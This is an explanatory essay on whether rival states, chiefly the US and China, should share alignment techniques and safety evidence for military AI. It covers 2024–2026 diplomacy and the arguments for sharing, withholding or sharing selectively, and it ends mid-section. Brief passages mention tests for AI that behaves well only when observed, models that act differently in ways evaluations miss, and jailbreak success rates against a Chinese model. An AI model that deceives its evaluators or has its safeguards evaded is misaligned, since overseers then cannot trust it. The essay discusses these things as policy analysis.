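# Whether rival states should share alignment techniques and safety evidence for military AI

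## What rival states could share about the safety of military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence analysis, planning or command. The United States and China are both building it into their forces, and each has reason to care how well the other's systems work, because a malfunction on one side could kill people on the other or start a fight that neither government wanted. But a state that helps its rival prevent malfunctions may also make the rival's forces stronger or its leaders more willing to take risks. Whether rivals should share what they know about making military AI safe is therefore disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what they would share.

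In a hypothetical case, an air-defence unit on a disputed coast uses a trained program to classify radar tracks as friendly, civilian or hostile. In the training recordings, nearly every hostile aircraft flew with its transponder (the radio device airliners use to identify themselves) switched off, so the program learned to treat a silent transponder as a sign of an enemy. It passed its tests because they drew on the same recordings. Then, during a crisis, an airliner with a broken transponder strays towards the coast. The program labels it hostile, and an officer with ninety seconds to decide accepts the label and fires. The error came from a rule the program had learned in training, which its operators did not intend, rather than from hacking or a malfunction.

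### Alignment and safety evidence

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its operators intend. The air-defence program was misaligned in this sense. An alignment technique is a method for producing or checking alignment. Some techniques change the system. In training on human preferences, for example, people compare the system's outputs, and the training favours the ones they prefer. Other techniques examine the system. Tests for deception, for example, check whether it behaves well only when it appears to be under observation. For the air-defence program, a useful technique might be to search for small changes in a radar track that switch the label from civilian to hostile.

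Safety evidence means the test results, procedures, incident records or proofs that a state could offer to show that a system behaves as intended. A rival can use this evidence to judge that state's system, whereas it can use a shared alignment technique to improve its own.

A well-aligned weapon, in this sense, hits what its operators want it to hit, whether or not their purposes are peaceful. If they are planning an invasion, alignment helps them carry it out. Much of the disagreement about sharing starts from this fact.

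Military AI also includes systems that are not weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists military uses that range from intelligence collection and targeting recommendations to command and control, autonomous manoeuvre and routine office work. A mistake in an intelligence program can do as much harm as one in a missile battery if a commander takes the program's output as fact.

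### Five things a state could share

The least revealing thing a state can share is a general principle, such as a declaration that only a human may order the use of nuclear weapons. This discloses almost nothing about the state's engineering, but it gives a rival little to rely on because it does not show how any system works.

States could also share incident reports, which describe failures and near misses (failures that could have caused serious harm but were caught in time). The state that shot down the airliner in the example could tell its rival that the cause was a misidentification, not an order to attack, and this might prevent a war. If it also explained the transponder's role, the rival could look for the same flaw in its own air defences. But the rival would then know that an attacking aircraft with its transponder switched on might get through.

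A state could go further and share evidence about systems that are working normally. This might be a table of error rates under different conditions, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such material could reassure a rival that an air-defence network will not fire at random. But error rates also show where a system performs badly, which tells a rival how to attack it.

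A state could also share written methods, such as a manual on how to find and remove flaws like the one in the radar program. The manual need not describe any of that state's own weapons, but the rival could use it to improve systems that the state has never seen and may one day have to face.

A state would reveal the most by handing over working tools, such as testing software and its data, or by sending engineers. People who work side by side pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can fully write down, and this may be most of what a difficult technique requires. The rival receiving help would also reveal information, because engineers cannot repair its system without looking at it. It might refuse the help for that reason alone.

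The order is only a rough one. A frank incident report can give away more than a vague manual.

### How sharing differs from arms control and confidence-building

Unlike arms control, sharing safety knowledge does not limit how many weapons a state may have, of what kind, or where. If one state gave another the design of a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, the second state would have as many warheads as before.

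Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications or regular talks, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their arms. Lonergan classes the recent US–China steps on AI as confidence-building measures. She argues that they are not arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between the two, and they come without verification or enforcement.

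Sharing principles, incident reports and some evidence about a state's own systems fits comfortably within confidence-building. Sharing written methods, tools or engineers fits less well, because a working method can change what the rival's weapons do, not only what the rival knows. The Cold War record of hotlines and notifications therefore helps answer only part of the question.

### The diplomatic record from 2024 to December 2026

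Well before the recent agreements, China warned in a 2021 position paper that Lonergan cites that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party, so the two governments do not fear quite the same things.

In the first agreement on the subject, in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covered only that decision, not targeting, conventional weapons or the AI systems that might advise a leader making it.

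President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The American motives were partly competitive. Former US officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had spoken of a planned safety protocol in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), and said the dialogue was going well because the United States was "in the lead".

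By September the American agenda had become more specific. According to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) noted that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

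The answer came within the week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, but their wording differs slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and that the next exchange would occur "by" November 2026, while the Chinese State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it and that the exchange would occur "in" November.

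The two governments also used different names for the subject. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House called it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. A more important problem, which Berkowitz also pointed out, is that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

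Beijing's account of the leaders' meeting also affirmed that AI must stay under human control, a phrase that Lonergan reads as an echo of the 2024 statement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported, separately from the eight outcomes, that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement light on details. Xinhua described the AI channel and the military memorandum as separate projects, though an accident with a military AI system could plausibly fall under either.

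### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced an agreement that would be the broadest commitment so far if both governments hold to it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which he said the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that such systems should have no autonomy "for major military actions". Later in the interview he described the agreement as a rule that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

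These are three different rules. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps a supply program's choice of road. "Major military actions" leaves out small engagements, where an accident is most likely to begin. A rule about launching an operation does not cover what the machines may do once it is under way.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is different again. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. His statement covers all AI, civilian and military, and doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua presented it as Xi's own view, and the agreement it reported was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Euronews' *Trump rejects global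 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a sharper contrast between the leaders, with Trump warning at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

None of this contradicts Bessent, and a government may agree in private to something it leaves out of its press release. But the only evidence for the specific commitment on military AI is one American official's statement. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

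Even a firm promise to keep a human involved would not ensure that a military AI is aligned. In the air-defence example, the officer saw the label, had ninety seconds to decide, and fired, so the state would have kept its promise and still shot down the airliner. A better-trained program might have prevented this, as might an officer who knew how the program tended to fail.

### Whether the November dialogue met

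It is unclear from public reporting whether the session due in November took place. According to the Wallstreetcn news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry in October when the dialogue would first meet, and spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department.

On 10 November two members of Trump's cabinet described the US-China talks on AI somewhat differently. Bessent said in a speech that the dialogue had begun, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that there had been conversations at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce on it", as quoted in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Both can be right if officials had talked but not yet agreed on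 anything.

The Shenzhen summit followed nine days later. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, scheduled a discussion for 23 November titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Its notice described the two countries as moving forward with the dialogue and the channel but did not report any session. If the formal meeting took place, its results had not become public by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

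### What has changed hands so far

Neither government is publicly known to have given the other an alignment technique for military AI, though one could have done so secretly. Researchers in both countries publish alignment work that any military can read, but this is not known to reflect a decision by either state to help the other's forces.

In the same speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would count as sharing written methods, and it is the closest the two governments have come to sharing safety work, but it is still only an expectation. The phrase "before their release" also suggests the models that companies sell to the public more than the software in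 a missile battery. Otherwise the two governments have traded principles and agreed to build a channel for incident reports. They have announced no exchange of tools, engineers or test results from military systems.

There are three positions on whether rival states should go further. Those who favour sharing hold that a rival's unreliable military AI endangers everyone, so a state protects itself by helping to fix it. Those who favour withholding hold that safer AI is also more usable, so helping would strengthen or embolden an adversary. Those who favour selective sharing hold that some knowledge lowers the danger without adding much to a rival's strength, and that states should share only that part.

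## The view that rivals should share

Supporters of sharing argue that it serves a state's own interests, even if the state neither trusts its rival nor wishes it well, because the rival's unreliable AI endangers that state too. Some supporters also want talks because they would provide intelligence about the rival and set up a channel before a crisis comes.

### The shared-danger argument

A malfunction can harm the other state directly. The airliner in the air-defence example might have belonged to the rival. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) lists the harm an AI-enabled military system could do to another country: dead and injured civilians, wrecked infrastructure, lost military equipment and environmental damage. Her article came out of a Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not speak for their governments) that the Brookings Institution and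 Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

The other state may also mistake the malfunction for an attack. Sisson divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The crisis may start with a technical failure, such as a model error that engineers could find, one they cannot find because the model's workings are opaque, or a signal distorted by something in the natural world. The other state sees only the action, and a missile that a faulty program launched looks the same on radar as one that a general ordered. If the injured state strikes back with its own AI-enabled weapons, those can fail too, and the crisis may escalate.

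Chinese writers particularly emphasize this danger. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, notes that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions, so a state that sees one activate often cannot tell which kind of attack it may be facing.

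Finally, neither state can prevent the other's accidents by itself. It can test its own weapons thoroughly, keep its ships further away and give its officers more time, but it cannot fix faults in the other's software. Some failures may appear only when the two sides' systems interact, and neither side can properly test for those alone. Each state therefore gains if the other's systems become more reliable. The American research organisation RAND drew this conclusion in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which said that the United States may wish "to keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety".

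### What American advocates ask for

The best-known official proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body that Congress created in 2018. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and predicted that Russia and China would probably not honor any commitment to one. It also expected both countries to field systems tested less rigorously than American ones, and it thought that such systems could accidentally escalate a conflict.

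The Commission was cautious about sharing. It wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to fund research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an advanced autonomous weapon. It said the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate", to prevent the weapons from spreading or escaping control. These methods cover much less than alignment as a whole. They would keep a thief from operating the air-defence battery in the example, but they would not correct the program's mistake about the airliner.

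Jason Matheny, a commissioner who worked mainly on cooperation with allies (Eye on AI, 2020) and later headed RAND, was looking for something broader, which he called a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. They appeal to advocates of sharing because they make a warhead harder to misuse without making its explosion any larger. In a note to its recommendation, the NSCAI said that the United States had shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and that an AI equivalent would have to reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without greatly improving that system's military performance. The Commission did not know whether any such technology existed, but it said the government should consider sharing it case by case if someone developed it.

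The Commission also wanted talks with both rivals, where American officials would explain how an unsafe system could start a war and why rigorous testing matters. It hoped the talks might lead to rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They might also lead to "automated escalation tripwires" built into the systems, which would prevent them from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human intervention.

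In the Brookings–Tsinghua article, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, proposes that the two countries exchange their existing principles for testing and evaluating military AI, along with documents describing the process, but "not code". The exchange would cover AI in surveillance, command and control, and weapons. He would also have each side announce its military exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterwards tell the other what it had learned about safety. These proposals come close to sharing written methods. Kahl acknowledges that the openness needed to build confidence may also expose weaknesses or help spies.

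### What Chinese advocates ask for

Qi Haotian of Peking University makes the most explicit Chinese request for sharing, though tentatively, in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026). He first asks for hotlines and prompt notice of accidents. He then suggests that the two countries might "perhaps even, in the future" share some of their testing practices and information about the safety of their algorithms, in a "limited and localized" way. He wants to make each side's forces easier for the other to understand, and so reduce the risk of a major misjudgment, but he does not propose that either side repair the other's weapons.

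Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls for stronger channels for reporting major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI. In his part of the Brookings–Tsinghua article, Sun proposes detailed logs that sort AI errors by nature and impact, and regular reports on cases where a system's decision differed sharply from what its operators expected, as when a drone misidentifies a target. He argues that, over time, these records would help separate failures caused by the model's own limits from those caused by outside events. He also wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a real failure from a hostile act.

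But in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already agree on in military matters and not to rush into technical cooperation. He says verification is difficult, the two sides lack trust, and nuclear weapons and other strategic forces are too sensitive for much openness in the near term. He sees considerably more room for cooperation outside the military.

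Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean and one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, supports the idea that rivals face a shared danger more clearly than the idea that they should share techniques to reduce it. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, which the newsletter Pekingnology carried in English, he called loss of control the most concerning risk from AI and said that humanity must keep ultimate control. He was speaking about AI in general and did not call for states to exchange military methods. Xue also helps lead CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), CnAISDA says AI governance needs the participation of countries around the world.

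None of these four calls for the United States to help make Chinese weapons more reliable. They mostly call for ways to find out quickly whether an incident was an accident. If the United States developed a permissive action link for AI, China might therefore have little interest in accepting it.

### Claims about civilian AI

Much of the writing in favour of sharing concerns civilian frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models that companies sell or release to the public. A prominent example is Knight and Singer's (2026) *Foreign Affairs* article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. They fear that a person anywhere in the world could use a model to design a dangerous pathogen or attack a power grid. Their main evidence is an American government test of R1-0528, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. The model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time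 when testers used standard methods of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models.

Knight and Singer want the two countries to discuss how to run safety tests. Topics would include how to organise red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and how to use harmless substitutes in a laboratory to measure whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds. The countries could also compare safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use. Each would withhold its testers' specific tactics and anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

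Other advocates also focus on civilian systems. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States and China to develop guardrails that keep either side's systems from causing a catastrophe, but they discuss military confidence-building only briefly. An article from Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao works, identifies misuse by terrorists, criminals and other nonstate actors as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation.

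These arguments apply only partly to weapons. When a criminal misuses a chatbot, either government could be a victim, and a chatbot that refuses to help him gives neither army much help. But a missile battery's likely target is one of the two governments. The DeepSeek result measures how well a model resists misuse by its users, so it is poor evidence about whether Chinese military AI misidentifies aircraft. Such misuse is also a smaller problem for a weapon that only trained soldiers can operate. The fear of losing control over AI applies better, since armed forces may build on the same general-purpose models that companies sell. A method that kept those models under human control would then matter to armed forces as well as companies.

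### Learning about the rival

Even if rival states share no techniques, talks may show each side what the other is doing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this argument at a public event that Chow reported on. Talking, she said, is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. For military AI, this knowledge could help in a crisis, because an officer who knows how the other side tests its drones and how they tend to fail has a better chance of recognising a malfunction.

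Talks can be informative even when they fail. According to Knight and Singer, the United States sent technical experts to its May 2024 meeting with China in Geneva, while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They blame this mismatch for the meeting's failure, but the meeting still showed the American side what Beijing wanted to talk about.

Chu's argument could also undermine the talks it defends. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can read this too, and if they believe the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they have good reason to say little and keep their engineers at home.

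### Channels before a crisis

Advocates also argue that governments cannot set up a useful channel once a crisis has begun, because the officers on each side must already know whom to call and what information to exchange. Qi would limit the channel to establishing whether an anomaly is real, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has faked it, leaving questions of blame for later. Kahl adds that AI may threaten the channel itself, since a fake of an official's voice could pass for a real message. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to verify voices and texts, and to promise not to imitate each other's communications.

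Preparing the people involved may take even longer than preparing the equipment. RAND takes the history of permissive action links as evidence that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Knight and Singer want narrow talks on AI risks that continue regardless of the wider relationship. They would include researchers who work outside government but close to it, and they suggest that Britain, which has its own AI Security Institute, could talk to both sides when relations between them are bad. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* calls for talks between government technical experts and endorses a proposal by Kyle Chan of Brookings for official channels, nonbinding guidelines and limited sharing of incident information.

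The argument for a hotline is the easiest part of the case to accept, because a hotline costs little and reveals no information until someone uses it. It is also the part least relevant to alignment techniques, since a government could want a good hotline and still refuse to explain how it tests its weapons.

### What the case needs to be true

Suppose a rival's system has a probability p of causing a serious accident in a given year, and such an accident would do the other state harm H, including the risk that it leads to war. If help with safety would lower the probability to q, it would reduce the helping state's expected harm by (p − q) × H a year. That state should share if this reduction is greater than C, the yearly harm from facing a rival whose forces have become stronger or leaders bolder.

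Nobody can reliably quantify this comparison. Sisson writes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis involving AI, and Sun attributes this to a shortage of data about real failures. Advocates of sharing rely instead on several assumptions, each of which could be disputed.

Supporters of sharing assume that the rival will field the system with or without help. If the rival would otherwise keep an unreliable weapon out of service, helping could increase the danger. Brundage and Werner argue that China will inevitably have very powerful AI, even if it stays behind the United States. Even if that is right, Chinese commanders might not deploy a weapon they knew to be unreliable.

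The case for sharing also depends on the rival lacking the knowledge on offer and being willing to use it. The NSCAI found little evidence that Russia or China had testing procedures as rigorous as the American ones, partly because neither had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It acknowledged that their procedures were secret, "if they exist at all". Any secret procedures may still be good, in which case p is already low and help would change little. A military may also suspect that a safety tool from its main adversary is a trap, and not use it.

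Finally, C must be small. RAND cautions that the United States must take care not to advance Chinese AI while helping to make it safer. Brundage and Werner favour cooperation but concede that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined" in practice. For weapons, advocates must also assume that leaders who trust their AI will not become so much more willing to use it that the added danger outweighs the accidents avoided.

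## The view that rivals should withhold

Opponents of sharing can accept that a rival's unreliable AI endangers everyone and still think it a mistake to help fix it. They expect a stronger or bolder rival to do more harm than the accidents that sharing would prevent. Most people who make this case write about AI cooperation with China in general, and some would still allow certain exchanges.

### Reliability as military strength

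An army gets little use from a weapon that its commanders do not trust. If the rival in the air-defence example learned how to correct its program's mistaken rule about transponders, its battery would shoot down fewer airliners. In a war, it would also waste fewer missiles on civilian aircraft and miss fewer bombers that flew with their transponders on. The correction would therefore make the battery deadlier to the helping state's pilots.

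The US government treats unreliability as a military handicap. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Breaking Defense, the White House wrote that experts often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense". *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that nobody should want an AI that sometimes confuses North Korea with Italy to control nuclear weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the United States may put its military at a disadvantage against China if it lowers its safety standards to adopt AI faster.

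These arguments are for making American AI more reliable and don't cover what to tell China. But if unreliable AI weakens the American military, it presumably weakens the Chinese one too. RAND draws that conclusion and warns that more trustworthy AI would more likely be given strategically important roles and could make China a more formidable competitor.

This argument applies mainly to written methods, working tools and visiting engineers, because a rival could use them to repair its own systems. It has little force against sharing general principles or evidence about the sharing state's own weapons. Whether it applies to an incident report depends on what the report contains. Telling the rival that a missile launch was an accident would not improve its air defences, but explaining the flaw in the program might.

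One objection to withholding is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway, so withholding only delays them. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Such a lead is more clearly valuable in a race between laboratories than for weapons that take years to buy and field, although a software update can reach an existing weapon much sooner.

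### Safer systems and bolder use

A January 2025 RAND commentary compares safety technology to car equipment, warning that giving Chinese organisations "seatbelts and brakes" could help them "drive faster and more dangerously". The concern is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks and may end up no safer. According to RAND, American policymakers had the same worry about giving Pakistan permissive action links, since better control over its nuclear weapons might have led Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

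In the air-defence example, a commander who trusted the corrected program might give the officer thirty seconds to decide instead of ninety, or let the battery fire without him. Political leaders might send more drones closer to the other side's ships. If help halved the chance of an accident on each patrol but the rival then flew three times as many patrols, accidents would rise by half. RAND is particularly concerned about systems that become slightly safer but remain unreliable, because a military might think them good enough to deploy and then end up in a crisis it didn't intend.

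This argument is hard to limit to one kind of sharing. RAND prefers talks on nontechnical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk, but concedes that some of these could have the same effect. Even a hotline might encourage recklessness if leaders counted on it to get them out of trouble. The argument does not apply to principles that restrict what a military may do, such as a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

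The formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) supports an argument against sharing. In the model, two states race to deploy a new technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that is fairly safe, or deploy a more capable version, which improves its chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Making the capable version safer reduces the danger directly, but it can also tempt a state to deploy that version instead of choosing a more cautious option. Sometimes the second effect is larger, and investing in safety raises the total risk.

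In this model, however, further safety improvements always lower the risk once the technology is safe enough, and that point comes sooner when the two states are more hostile. A bitter enemy would probably deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer mostly prevents accidents. If the model is right, the argument that safer technology encourages bolder use is weakest for the rivals that people are most reluctant to help.

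Risk compensation may also cancel only part of the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI laboratories and finds that faster racing offset 26 to 34 percent of the gain from more effective safety work. Neither model measures how real armies behave.

### Espionage and diversion

Other opponents worry mainly about what a rival could take during an exchange besides the safety methods themselves. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argue that Beijing exploits cooperation to acquire foreign technology and then puts some of it to military use.

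Their main example comes from nuclear power. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse at the core of its nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical, design and personal data from Westinghouse, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Similarly, in military AI, one state might share a testing tool to prevent accidents in air defence, and the other might pass it to a team building attack drones.

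De la Bruyère and Picarsic also predict that Beijing will offer cooperation on AI safety in return for easier access to American technology and data, and that it will break agreements that hold back the United States. They conclude that "cooperation should be earned, not assumed". China's interest in chip controls at the 2024 Geneva talks gives the first prediction some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) urged the United States to reject any deal that traded "chips for safety".

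Some members of Congress share this distrust. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue on AI would probably involve "intellectual property theft". In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But that extraction did not depend on any safety exchange, so the finding is better evidence that Chinese developers want American technology than that safety talks would help them get it.

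The Westinghouse case has a similar weakness. A company that helps build a reactor in another country has to reveal far more about the reactor's design than two governments would reveal about a drone by agreeing on how to test it.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic argue against almost all sharing, including agreements on principles, because they doubt Beijing's good faith on any subject. The narrower fear of theft applies mainly to shared software and visiting engineers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found little danger in writing shared protocols. These protocols record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write them.

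*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical best practices without negotiating over them, and that they exclude export controls and access to American models from the talks. This addresses the fear of a bad bargain, because Beijing could not trade promises about safety for chips, at least in those talks.

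James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). This could be true even if China is untrustworthy, but a government that sincerely wants to prevent accidents can still use the meetings to spy.

### Unreliability as a restraint

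Opponents of sharing can argue that a rival's distrust of its own weapons protects the other side better than a repair would, because a military may not use a weapon it doesn't trust. An officer who knows that his air-defense battery mistakes airliners for bombers might switch it off in peacetime or insist on a second check, and a general who doubts that his drones will follow orders is unlikely to plan a surprise attack around them. If the rival keeps a faulty system in storage, the yearly chance that it causes an accident is close to zero, and fixing it could only raise that chance, because the rival might then deploy it.

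The model by Stafford and colleagues supports this argument under some conditions. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state has little technical ability, the lagging state does not deploy a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. When the rivals are very hostile and the gap between them is small, the lagging state is willing to cut corners on safety.

The United States and China may be closer to the second case. Qi writes that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI and that each tries to catch up when the other deploys new systems. The unpredictability of language models has not put China's armed forces off them altogether. They have been looking to integrate the models across their command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment problems in national security.

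States have accepted known dangers for military advantage before. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Dwight Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war, but he wanted his forces to be able to stop an invasion even if they lost contact with him.

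A more basic problem is that a flaw restrains commanders only if they know about it. In the air-defence example, nobody knew of the flaw, because the program had passed its tests. The argument therefore works best for weapons that commanders already distrust, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

The argument for withholding counts against sharing methods, tools and engineers that would make a rival's systems more reliable, but not against sharing principles. It may even favour sharing some incident reports. If one state disclosed to the other that its air-defence program had shot down an airliner, without explaining how to fix the fault, the other's commanders might become more wary of their own program.

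### Why a rival may refuse help

Even if a state decides to share, its rival may not want the help. The rival may fear that a foreign tool contains a backdoor, hidden access that would let the tool's maker spy on or disable a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues count backdoors among the main risks of working with a rival on AI safety, and Pakistan had a similar fear about American help with nuclear safety.

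American officials think the same way about Chinese technology. The House Homeland Security Committee recalls that in 2012 the House intelligence committee called equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE a direct threat to American networks. It also warns that Chinese AI models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a Chinese general could raise similar concerns about an American testing tool.

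Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals who build tools together to check each other's claims should develop the software in the open and pay outsiders to find its flaws. That would be harder for a tool that a military uses on its own secret weapons. The fear of backdoors applies much less to a written manual, because the recipient's engineers can study it and write their own software from it. That fear is no reason to refuse principles or incident reports.

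Accepting help may also expose weakness. A military that asks how to stop its radar program from misidentifying airliners reveals, just by asking, that the program does so. Chu's remark about exploiting China's vulnerabilities would do little to reassure a Chinese officer considering such a request. This risk is a reason to refuse visiting engineers and to keep error rates and detailed incident reports secret, but not to refuse a manual that the recipient can use in private. A written method may therefore be the help that a rival would accept most readily, though it is among the things that opponents of sharing least want to give.

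Finally, a rival may believe that transparency favours the stronger side. If two states reveal the same amount, the stronger one has more means of acting on what it learns, and the weaker one may have been relying on secrecy to offset its weakness. Qi writes that AI-enabled reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use them or lose them. A state with that fear has good reason to hide how its forces detect threats and make decisions, though Qi does not draw this conclusion and still favours limited sharing.

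American officials' boasts about their lead have not made openness look safer. When Bessent described the planned talks in May 2026, he called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI, Semafor reported. This objection applies most strongly to evidence about working systems and least to general principles. RAND replies in part that the stronger side also has something to learn. All three of China's existing regulations on AI systems require some form of incident reporting, and RAND thinks the United States could benefit from that experience. But lessons from civilian regulation would do little to reassure a military worried about revealing the limits of its radar.

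## The view that rivals should share selectively

Few people on either side of the debate want to share everything or nothing. The NSCAI hoped for an AI version of the permissive action link but wanted the government to decide case by case. RAND worries about a stronger China but still recommends some talks. Supporters of selective sharing base their whole policy on such exceptions. They think that some safety knowledge would prevent accidents without strengthening a rival's forces much, and that a government can identify this knowledge before sharing anything.

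The exchange Bessent described in November would be selective. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to trade best practices for testing models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Each side could choose which practices to describe and keep its tools and results to itself.

### How Bucknall and colleagues sort the field

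Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities, think tanks and safety organisations, tried to decide systematically what rivals could safely work on together. Universities already check foreign partners against sanctions lists and consult export controls, but the group found that few of these checks consider the particular features of a given technology. It therefore set out four risks of cooperating on AI safety.

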